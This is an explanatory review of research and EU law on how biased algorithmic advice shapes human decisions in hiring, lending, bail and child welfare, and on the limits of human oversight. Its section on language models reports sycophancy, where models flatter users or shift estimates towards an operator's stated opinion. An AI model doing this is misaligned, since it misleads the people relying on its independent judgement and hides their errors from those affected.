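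Many operators also decide quickly. An algorithm trained on bail decisions that judges made in a few minutes might learn first reactions that those judges would have corrected with more time.

### Errors that outlast the advice

People who receive biased advice can also learn the bias. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments in which participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and participants said which colour was more common. Some participants saw a recommendation from a simulated AI with every picture. The AI was always wrong about pictures with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and right about all the others.

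In the second experiment, 199 participants judged 60 pictures with or without the AI and then 25 more without it. In the third, 197 participants judged 40 pictures with the AI and 40 without it, in either order. The table shows how often participants misjudged the type of picture that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment and order | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Second: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
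| Second: no AI throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Third: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake after they stopped receiving its advice. In the second experiment, they also extended the mistake to new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells. They classified an average of 2.91 of five such pictures in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 2.15 among people who had never seen its advice.

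Participants in the last row first practised alone and showed that they could do the task, yet they made as many errors as the others once the AI gave recommendations. Predicting first helped in Green and Chen's experiment, but their participants committed to an answer in each case before seeing the advice, whereas Vicente and Matute's saw the picture and the recommendation together.

Participants may have learned a new rule from the AI, or they may have needed time to start looking carefully again. The fall from 35% to 18% in the second experiment fits a gradual recovery better than the third experiment's results do. Vicente and Matute did not determine which explanation is right. Their participants were students and online volunteers, and a doctor with years of training might hold more firmly to an established rule.

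In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that warnings somewhat reduce the bias people pick up from AI. In an experiment with 198 people, those warned that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes misjudged about 14% of the critical pictures after the AI was removed, compared with 28% among those who had read no warning. In a further experiment, people who received the warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked alone throughout.

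### From a small bias to a larger one

Unlike Vicente and Matute, who chose their AI's bias, Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, let an algorithm learn a bias from people and then tested the algorithm's effect on others. In their first experiment, 50 participants looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

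Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new sets as more sad. Another 50 people then judged 300 sets each. After each judgment, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they switched about a third of the time. Their initial answers also drifted, from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block of trials with the network to 61.4% in the last.

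The same procedure with people in place of the network did not amplify the bias. People who had studied the first group's answers chose "more sad" 55% of the time, about the same as the first group, and participants who then saw these new answers did not become more biased. Participants who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person did become more biased, though less so than those who knew the answers came from an AI.

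The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were unreliable. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training it on other sets of labels that leaned towards "more sad" by the same 3 percentage points.

| Labels used for training | Labels that were correct | Network's lean towards "more sad" |
|---|---|---|
| True answers with a few switched | 97% | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 15 points |
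| Random answers | 50% | 50 points |

If the labels are random, the faces can't help predict them. The network is then most accurate when it always gives the slightly more common answer, so an answer that makes up 53% of the labels makes up 100% of the network's output.

Noise therefore made this network more biased, whereas in Cowgill's model noise can make an algorithm less biased, because the two learn from different kinds of data. Cowgill's recruiters choose inconsistently, but a fair interview then shows whether the applicant was any good. Glickman and Sharot's network had only the participants' opinions, with no later event to correct them. If an agency trains an algorithm on its caseworkers' risk ratings, nothing corrects those ratings either, and inconsistency would make the algorithm more biased. Inconsistency might help if the agency instead trains it on what happened to families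 after varied decisions.

The first experiment went through the loop only once. Researchers would have to train another network on the answers of the people the first one influenced, and repeat the process, to find out how far the bias would grow. Amplification is also not inevitable, since Glickman and Sharot found that people who worked with an accurate AI became more accurate.

### Biased recommendations about job applicants

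*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested biased advice in hiring. Its 528 participants completed 1,526 rounds of résumé screening for 16 occupations, ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Names and student societies signalled whether each applicant was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the researchers had checked that the work histories were about equally good.

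Participants worked without advice in one round and with recommendations from a simulated AI in the others. The AI treated the groups equally, favoured one group moderately or favoured it every time. To make the moderate bias realistic, Wilson and colleagues had three language models screen the résumés and matched their preferences. For high-status jobs, 84% of the moderately biased recommendations favoured white applicants over Black ones, and 61% favoured them over Hispanic ones. Other participants saw recommendations with the opposite preferences.

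Participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no advice or when the advice favoured neither group. When the AI favoured a group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. They followed the AI about as closely when it contradicted racial stereotypes as when it confirmed them, so selective adherence cannot explain the result. Even participants who considered the AI's recommendations poor or unimportant were influenced by them in some conditions.

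The advice had such a large effect partly because the applicants were equally qualified, so following it saved time without leading to a worse choice. Participants might have resisted more if the AI had recommended someone clearly worse. But recruiters often have to choose among similar applicants, and an AI that breaks every tie in favour of one group can exclude many people even if no single decision looks bad.

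Some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to measure unconscious associations, before they screened résumés. They were up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The associations measured by the test did not predict how people responded to the AI. Taking the test may have helped by making participants think about race, whatever their score.

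If a firm later trained an algorithm on choices like these, the training data would contain a strong preference for the favoured group. The firm's engineers might blame the recruiters' prejudice, even though the recruiters had shown none before they received the advice.

### Can noise limit the damage from biased advice?

A biased algorithm pushes every case in the same direction, while a biased human colleague is also erratic. In the simulations of Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied, the human's advice can do less harm. Four simulated officers meet residents on patrol, consult an adviser and decide whether to detain them. As described earlier, advice raises an officer's belief in a resident's guilt to the power *β*, and the officer detains anyone for whom the result is at least 0.5. Only a human adviser's advice also adds a random number between −0.5 and 0.5.

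The table shows this formula's results for officers whose beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, when the random number is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range.

| Direction of the advice | Residents detained, algorithm | Residents detained, equally biased person |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly towards detention (*β* = 0.25) | 94% | 80% |
| Towards detention (*β* = 0.5) | 75% | 67% |
| Neutral (*β* = 1) | 50% | 50% |
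| Away from detention (*β* = 2) | 29% | 33% |

Noise moves the results towards those of neutral advice, especially when the bias is strong. When biased advice has pushed officers well past the decision threshold, random changes can only reverse their decisions, which undoes part of the bias.

The most important assumption is that the advice contains no information about who is guilty. Officers' beliefs are also random, and neutral advice doesn't change them, so noise destroys no useful information. If an algorithm were biased but still good at telling guilty residents from innocent ones, noise would weaken both the bias and the useful information, and the net effect could be harmful.

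The comparison also assumes that the person and the algorithm are equally biased and that the algorithm's advice has no noise, though Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied acknowledge that modern AI systems can give varying answers. The helpful noise is in the colleague's advice, so the result does not justify inconsistency in the officers' own decisions.

Fewer wrong detentions overall can also hide new injustices. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 4% chance that a resident is guilty. With *β* = 0.25, the algorithm's advice raises this to 45%, and the officer lets the resident go. If the advice comes instead from an equally biased but noisy colleague, the officer detains the resident 45% of the time. In the simulations, random changes cancelled out over many encounters, so noisier advice did not make the total number of detentions more variable, but it could still change whether a particular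 resident was detained.

Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied recommend noisier human advice when an agency cannot test an algorithm properly. An agency could get much of the same protection by telling its officers to give untested advice less weight. This would reduce the effect of the bias without deciding cases by chance.

In their simulations, a polarised group of officers also responded to advice to detain but not to advice to release. The formula explains much of this. An officer who starts at 0.25 begins detaining people when *β* falls to 0.5, but one who starts at 0.75 stops only when *β* rises above 2.4, and the simulations used no value above 2. Real officers might not show the same asymmetry.

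### Language models that agree with the operator

A conversational language model may change its answer after the operator expresses an opinion, whereas a risk score stays the same when a judge disagrees with it. The tendency of such models to flatter or agree with users is called *sycophancy*. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by M. Cheng and co-authors, which found sycophantic responses across leading models. These responses could make people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict with someone, yet people trusted and preferred the models that gave them.

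That study concerned personal conflicts, so it does not show how often a model would change its estimate to match a caseworker's or loan officer's, but the effect of such a change can be calculated. Suppose the loan officer puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 0.65, below the required 0.70, and gives advice a weight of 0.6. If the model provides its independent estimate of 0.75, the combined estimate is 0.71 and the applicant gets the loan.

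Now suppose the officer mentions the 0.65 first and the model moves halfway towards it, to 0.70. The combined estimate is 0.68, and the officer rejects the applicant. The officer believes the advice had a weight of 0.6, but the model's independent estimate had a weight of only 0.3. If the 0.65 came from a false belief about the applicant's group, the model's advice repeats part of the officer's own error.

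Agreement from such a model is weak evidence that the operator is right. Suppose a caseworker's yes-or-no judgements are correct 70% of the time, and an independent adviser's are correct 80% of the time. If the two agree, the chance that the caseworker is right rises to 90%. If the adviser repeats the caseworker's opinion in half of all cases, agreement raises the chance to only 78%. If it always repeats the opinion, the chance stays at 70%.

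Disagreement is still informative when an adviser echoes the caseworker half the time. Such an adviser disagrees in 19% of cases, compared with 38% for an independent one, but when either disagrees, the caseworker is right only 37% of the time. A caseworker who has learned to expect agreement should therefore take an objection seriously.

Operators can make echoing less likely by asking for the model's assessment before giving their own and by describing the case without hinting at the answer they expect. An agency should also keep the whole conversation, not only the final recommendation. Otherwise its records will show only that a person and an AI agreed, and anyone who uses the records to audit decisions or train another algorithm may count one opinion twice.

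## Human oversight as a safeguard against biased advice

Lawmakers and agencies often respond to worries about biased algorithms by requiring *human oversight*, which means that a person reviews the output and can reject it. People who absorb an algorithm's mistakes, as participants in Vicente and Matute's experiments did, are badly placed to do this job. The case for oversight rests on four premises:

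1. The operator can notice that a recommendation is biased.
2. The operator wants to correct it.
3. The operator is free to correct it.
4. The operator's corrections do not add a worse bias.

Human oversight corrects biased advice only when people notice the bias, want to correct it and are free to act, and failures at each step add up. Suppose an algorithm wrongly rejects 100 applicants from group B. If recruiters notice the bias in 40% of these cases, want to correct 80% of those they notice, and are free to act in 75% of those, they reverse 24 of the rejections. The other 76 applicants remain rejected, even though the recruiters were usually willing and free to correct the bias they noticed.

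### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the current rule as a general ban with exceptions, such as explicit consent or contractual necessity.

The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a bank can say that a person decided even if its loan officer approves every recommendation within seconds. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, points out that many discrimination risks are similar for fully and partly automated decisions. Officials may lack the time or skill to check the advice properly, or may follow it to reduce their own responsibility.

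The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after SCHUFA calculated the applicant's score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In the model of the advised decision, Article 22 can therefore cover a score that operators weight very heavily, even if a person signs off on the decision. The court did not say how often a bank must depart from the scores to avoid the rule.

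The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council settled its negotiating position in October 2026. Negotiations with the other EU institutions come next, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. As of December 2026, the existing Article 22 still applies.

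Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further, because it also covers systems that only advise. It requires providers of high-risk AI to design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the appearance of this psychological concept in the law. Article 14 does not mention operators who follow advice selectively or override it because of their own prejudice.

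Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A grace period also covers types of system already on the market by those dates, as long as their design does not change significantly.

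### Can operators notice a biased recommendation?

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, tested the first premise in an online experiment with 260 German speakers, nearly half of them students. Participants helped fill two jobs, manager and software developer. For each job, they saw eight male applicants, each with a name, photo, age, career history and a suitability score from 0 to 100 that supposedly came from an algorithm. Participants could change any score.

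The researchers had paired each Turkish applicant with an equally qualified German one. Half of the participants saw nearly equal scores within each pair. The other half saw scores 10% lower for the Turkish applicants, and the algorithm then left every Turkish applicant off its shortlist.

Participants later said whether they thought the algorithm had favoured Germans. Of the 130 who saw biased scores, 54 said yes, so about 58% did not notice the bias. But 15 of the 130 who saw fair scores also said yes. If 15 people in the first group would have said yes whatever scores they saw, only 39 of the other 115, or about a third, said yes because of the biased scores.

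Participants nevertheless made larger corrections to the biased scores, averaging 11.8 on the researchers' measure of correction size, compared with 9.5 for fair scores. The published averages for each applicant imply that corrections to the biased scores narrowed the gap between Turkish applicants and their German counterparts by about 6 points. Since the gap was at most 10 points, participants as a group removed more than half of a bias that most of them did not report. Individuals varied widely, and some cut a single score by 80 points or more.

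Participants who made larger corrections were no more likely to report the bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that these participants may have corrected scores that didn't match an applicant's qualifications without noticing what the errors had in common. A recruiter who does this helps the applicants in one batch but has no reason to tell the employer that the algorithm is faulty. In the experiment, the corrections didn't help any applicants, because the researchers had set the shortlist in advance.

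Dissatisfaction with the shortlist was a better sign that someone had noticed the bias. In the manager round, 43 of the 83 dissatisfied participants who had seen biased scores reported the bias, compared with 11 of the 47 satisfied ones. But most people who disliked a shortlist had other reasons. Across both versions of the experiment, participants made 286 complaints about shortlists, asking for more experienced applicants in 101 and for more varied backgrounds in only 44.

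Participants with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were less likely to report bias against Turkish applicants, although these feelings explained only about 5% of the variation. The analysis also included the 130 participants who saw fair scores, for whom "no bias" was the right answer. People with negative feelings may therefore be less willing to allege discrimination against Turkish people in any circumstances, whether or not they are worse at spotting it. Neither positive feelings towards Turkish people nor opinions of Turkish managers significantly predicted whether participants reported bias.

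The evidence that attitudes affected the corrections is weaker still. Participants with more positive feelings towards Turkish people made larger corrections for the manager job, but not for the developer job. The measure also counted corrections in both directions and for all applicants, so it does not show that these participants were helping Turkish applicants in particular.

Bias may be harder to notice at work, where nobody arranges applicants in matched pairs. Suppose an algorithm recommends 50% of applicants from group A and 40% of equally good applicants from group B. If a recruiter sees 20 applicants from each group, the algorithm will have recommended at least as many from group B as from group A nearly a third of the time. The recruiter would need to see about 200 from each group before the expected gap was twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. An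 employer with several recruiters could reach that number quickly by combining their records.

### Do they want to correct it?

Operators who know that an algorithm is biased may still follow it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Each professional's pay rose with the performance of one of the applicants they had chosen.

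Some professionals decided alone, and others saw grades from one of two AI systems. The "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. This removed most of the difficulty of noticing the bias.

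The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, but they did not follow either closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more money by following either AI completely, so those with the generic AI had a financial reason to accept its discrimination.

Even this weak influence changed who was successful. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

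The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices. Before the task, they had said which kinds of applicants they favoured, and people in each country tended to prefer their compatriots. The effect of these preferences was about the same whether the professionals had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. This eases one worry behind the study, that prejudiced people might use an accurate, fair score as a baseline from which to discriminate more precisely.

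Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic AI more often when it agreed with them. But the same pattern would appear without selective use of the advice if a preference pushed every decision in one direction by the same amount, because people would then agree more often with advice that pointed the same way. On that reading, the professionals' decisions under oversight reflected their own prejudice as much as before, along with some of the algorithm's.

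The experiment found that professionals followed both systems equally, but they relied so little on the advice that a modest drop in reliance on the generic AI would have been hard to detect. The evidence that professionals do not care about the warning is therefore weaker than the evidence that a warning does not stop a biased AI from influencing decisions.

Interviews with 13 participants suggest one reason people might not correct a known bias. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer, put its interests before their own view of fairness, and did not want to challenge its guidelines. These volunteers may not be typical, but an employer that wants its staff to correct biased advice would be wise to tell them so.

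### Are they free to, and do they make things better?

An operator who has the formal right to override an algorithm may still have good reason not to. The AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But operators with that authority can still fear being blamed for an override, and this fear can lead them to follow advice even when they have noticed that it is biased.

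Suppose two defendants, one from group A and one from group B, both have a 0.85 chance of success, and the judge knows this. The algorithm correctly scores the first at 0.85 and recommends release, but wrongly scores the second at 0.70 and recommends detention. As in the earlier example, the judge normally requires a 0.80 chance of success to release a defendant, but fear of blame raises this to 0.89 when the algorithm recommends detention. The judge therefore releases the first defendant and detains the second. These decisions match the algorithm's biased recommendations, even though the judge has no prejudice and was not misled by the score.

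Operators who act on their doubts can also make new mistakes. Suppose 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong and the operator corrects four of them. If the operator also wrongly overrides more than four of the 90 sound recommendations, oversight increases the number of errors. Operators need to be more selective about overriding an algorithm when it is more accurate.

Oversight can widen the gap in errors between groups even when every override is correct. Suppose an algorithm wrongly rejects 10 applicants from group A and 20 from group B. A recruiter who sympathises more with group A reverses eight of these rejections in group A and six in group B. Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 16, but the difference between the groups grows from 10 to 12. An employer that counted only the errors its recruiters caught would consider the system a success and miss the wider gap.

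Field evidence on whether human discretion reduces racial disparities is mixed. Discretion widened the racial gap in Kentucky's bail decisions relative to the algorithm's recommendations, but narrowed it in Allegheny County's child-abuse screening. A law that requires oversight everywhere will therefore help in some places and do harm in others, unless someone checks its effects in each place.

### Green's critique and the replies

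Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Yiling Chen, concluded that governments should stop treating human oversight as their main protection against faulty algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that the evidence does not show people can do what these policies ask.

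Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a questionable algorithm look acceptable. An agency might reject a biased tool that would decide alone, but adopt it on the assurance that officials will catch its errors. If the officials miss errors, the agency and the vendor can blame them, even though they had little control over the outcome.

Green would replace this with *institutional oversight*. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and present evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Article 14 is less demanding because it requires a system that people can oversee effectively but does not expressly require a trial showing that their oversight reduces the system's errors or bias.

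Some overseers do succeed, which is one objection to Green. Allegheny's hotline staff were less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had made wrong, and about 10% of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study outperformed the algorithm. These cases count against a claim that oversight never works, but they fit Green's proposal well, since an agency with results like Allegheny's could present them as its evidence.

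Oversight may also serve purposes that experiments on bias do not measure. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, lists accountability, empathy and protection from discrimination among the dimensions of fairness that human oversight can support. A claimant who loses her benefits may reasonably want to explain her situation to someone who can understand it and must answer for the decision. That is a good reason to keep a caseworker, even one who rarely spots a biased score, but it does not justify adopting a biased score in the expectation that the caseworker will correct it.

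In practice, demanding evidence first can delay useful tools. Unaided officials discriminate too, and in the trial by Grimon and Mills, giving child-protection workers a risk score reduced injuries and racial disparities. An agency that had to wait for proof would have left more children at risk in the meantime. It could reduce this risk by introducing the tool as a randomised trial, which would also produce the evidence. However, a small town with 50 cases a year could not learn much from its own trial and would have to rely on results from elsewhere.

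The people who carry out institutional oversight can also be biased or careless. They might accept a vendor's figures without checking them, just as a loan officer might accept a score. But unlike an operator working through a queue one file at a time, they have time to examine thousands of decisions together. Based on their own results, Gaudeul and colleagues similarly recommend moving from reliance on individual overseers to an integrated system that also monitors overrides and outcomes.

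### Hiding the decision subject's group

If operators cannot tell which group a person belongs to, they cannot act on a dislike of the group or a false belief about it. Removing group membership from the algorithm's inputs is a different measure, and it leaves the operator's prejudice untouched. Group membership can be hidden from officials who decide from paper files, although a name, school or address may still reveal it, but it cannot be hidden in a courtroom hearing.

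*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports the best-known test of hiding personal details from decision-makers, a field experiment with French employers that did not involve an algorithm. Employers who received anonymous résumés became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. The employers had volunteered for the experiment, and many had apparently been favouring minority candidates, for example by making allowances for weak points in their résumés. Anonymity prevents this favourable treatment as well as discrimination. In Virginia's courts, hiding defendants' ages would similarly have stopped judges from showing the leniency that protected young people from most of the risk tool's effect.

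Hiding group membership from operators also makes it harder for them to oversee a biased algorithm. Participants in the German hiring experiment could recognise discrimination against Turkish applicants only because they saw names and photos. Without these, a participant might notice that two similar applicants had different scores, but not know why. Hiding group membership is therefore most useful when the main problem is the operator's prejudice and someone else can test the algorithm.

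### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

Operators who must write down their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's advice have to look at the case, which counters automation bias. This method also helped Green and Chen's participants use the risk score more evenly for Black and white defendants. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it as one of several ways to make people think before accepting AI advice. Together, these methods reduced over-reliance compared with adding explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

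The method does not correct a prejudice in the first estimate, and it may make that estimate harder to change. The loan officer who wrongly puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 0.65 might otherwise have accepted a score of 0.75, but may be reluctant to contradict a recorded estimate. The first estimates are still useful because they give the institution the record of unassisted judgements it needs to measure how the advice affects the gap between groups.

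### Requiring reasons for overrides

Requiring a written reason can discourage overrides that come from a bad mood or from a preference the operator could not defend. The reason can also expose a mistaken belief, which the institution can check against outcomes. Kentucky's requirement was too weak for this, because judges could give a reason such as "flight risk" without explaining what they knew about the defendant.

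Requiring extra work from people who override an algorithm can discourage them from correcting it. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who had to supply a correction for each error they reported left more wrong suggestions uncorrected. If an algorithm is biased against group B, requiring reasons only for overrides adds work to the decisions that would help group B. An agency could avoid this imbalance by also requiring reasons in a random sample of cases where the operator followed the advice. Operators then couldn't be sure that agreeing would be less work, though the agency would have to pay for the extra time.

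### Telling operators what happened

Seeing the outcome of each case made Green and Chen's participants less accurate and less even-handed, even though such feedback should correct mistaken beliefs, including those about how much weight to give the algorithm. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study complained that they never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was good, because good decisions often end badly. If a judge releases ten defendants who each have a 0.90 chance of success, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will fail. A judge who becomes stricter after every failure will soon be too strict. The low-skill judges in Angelova and colleagues' study overreacted to single cases in a similar way.

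Operators might learn more from aggregate results, such as the repayment rate of all group B borrowers at a given score. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and potential biases, but the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not test this. Aggregate results also leave out everyone the operator rejected. A lender who believes that group B rarely repays, and so approves only its strongest applicants, may see an excellent repayment rate and conclude that being strict works. To correct the belief, the lender would need repayment data on applicants near the threshold, which could perhaps be collected by approving a small random sample of them. Feedback of any kind does little to correct bias that comes from disliking the group.

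### Auditing overrides by group

An audit compares how operators treat people from different groups who have the same score, and can reveal unequal treatment that the operators are unaware of. As in the case of the loan officer who favoured group A, the auditor has to examine all decisions, not just overrides, and needs data on outcomes to distinguish prejudice from private information.

Many organisations lack the data needed to detect bias because they do not record ethnicity or other sensitive characteristics. Amendments to the AI Act now allow deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to process such data in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Deployers must show that other data would not be enough, restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The European Union says it allows this because harmful bias can come from a deployer's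 actions as well as from the system. The amendments are therefore more relevant to prejudiced overrides than anything in Article 14.

Auditing individual operators requires many cases. Suppose a caseworker overrides 30% of unfavourable recommendations for group A and 20% for group B. The auditor would need about 150 such recommendations from each group before the difference was twice its standard error. If the caseworker receives 30 from each group a year, that takes five years. Combining data from several caseworkers gives an answer sooner, but as in Kentucky, the gap may then come from differences between offices.

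Operators who expect an audit may also protect themselves by never overriding the algorithm. Their override rates would then be 0% for both groups, and all of a biased algorithm's errors would go uncorrected. An audit can discourage this only if it also counts the wrong recommendations that operators followed.
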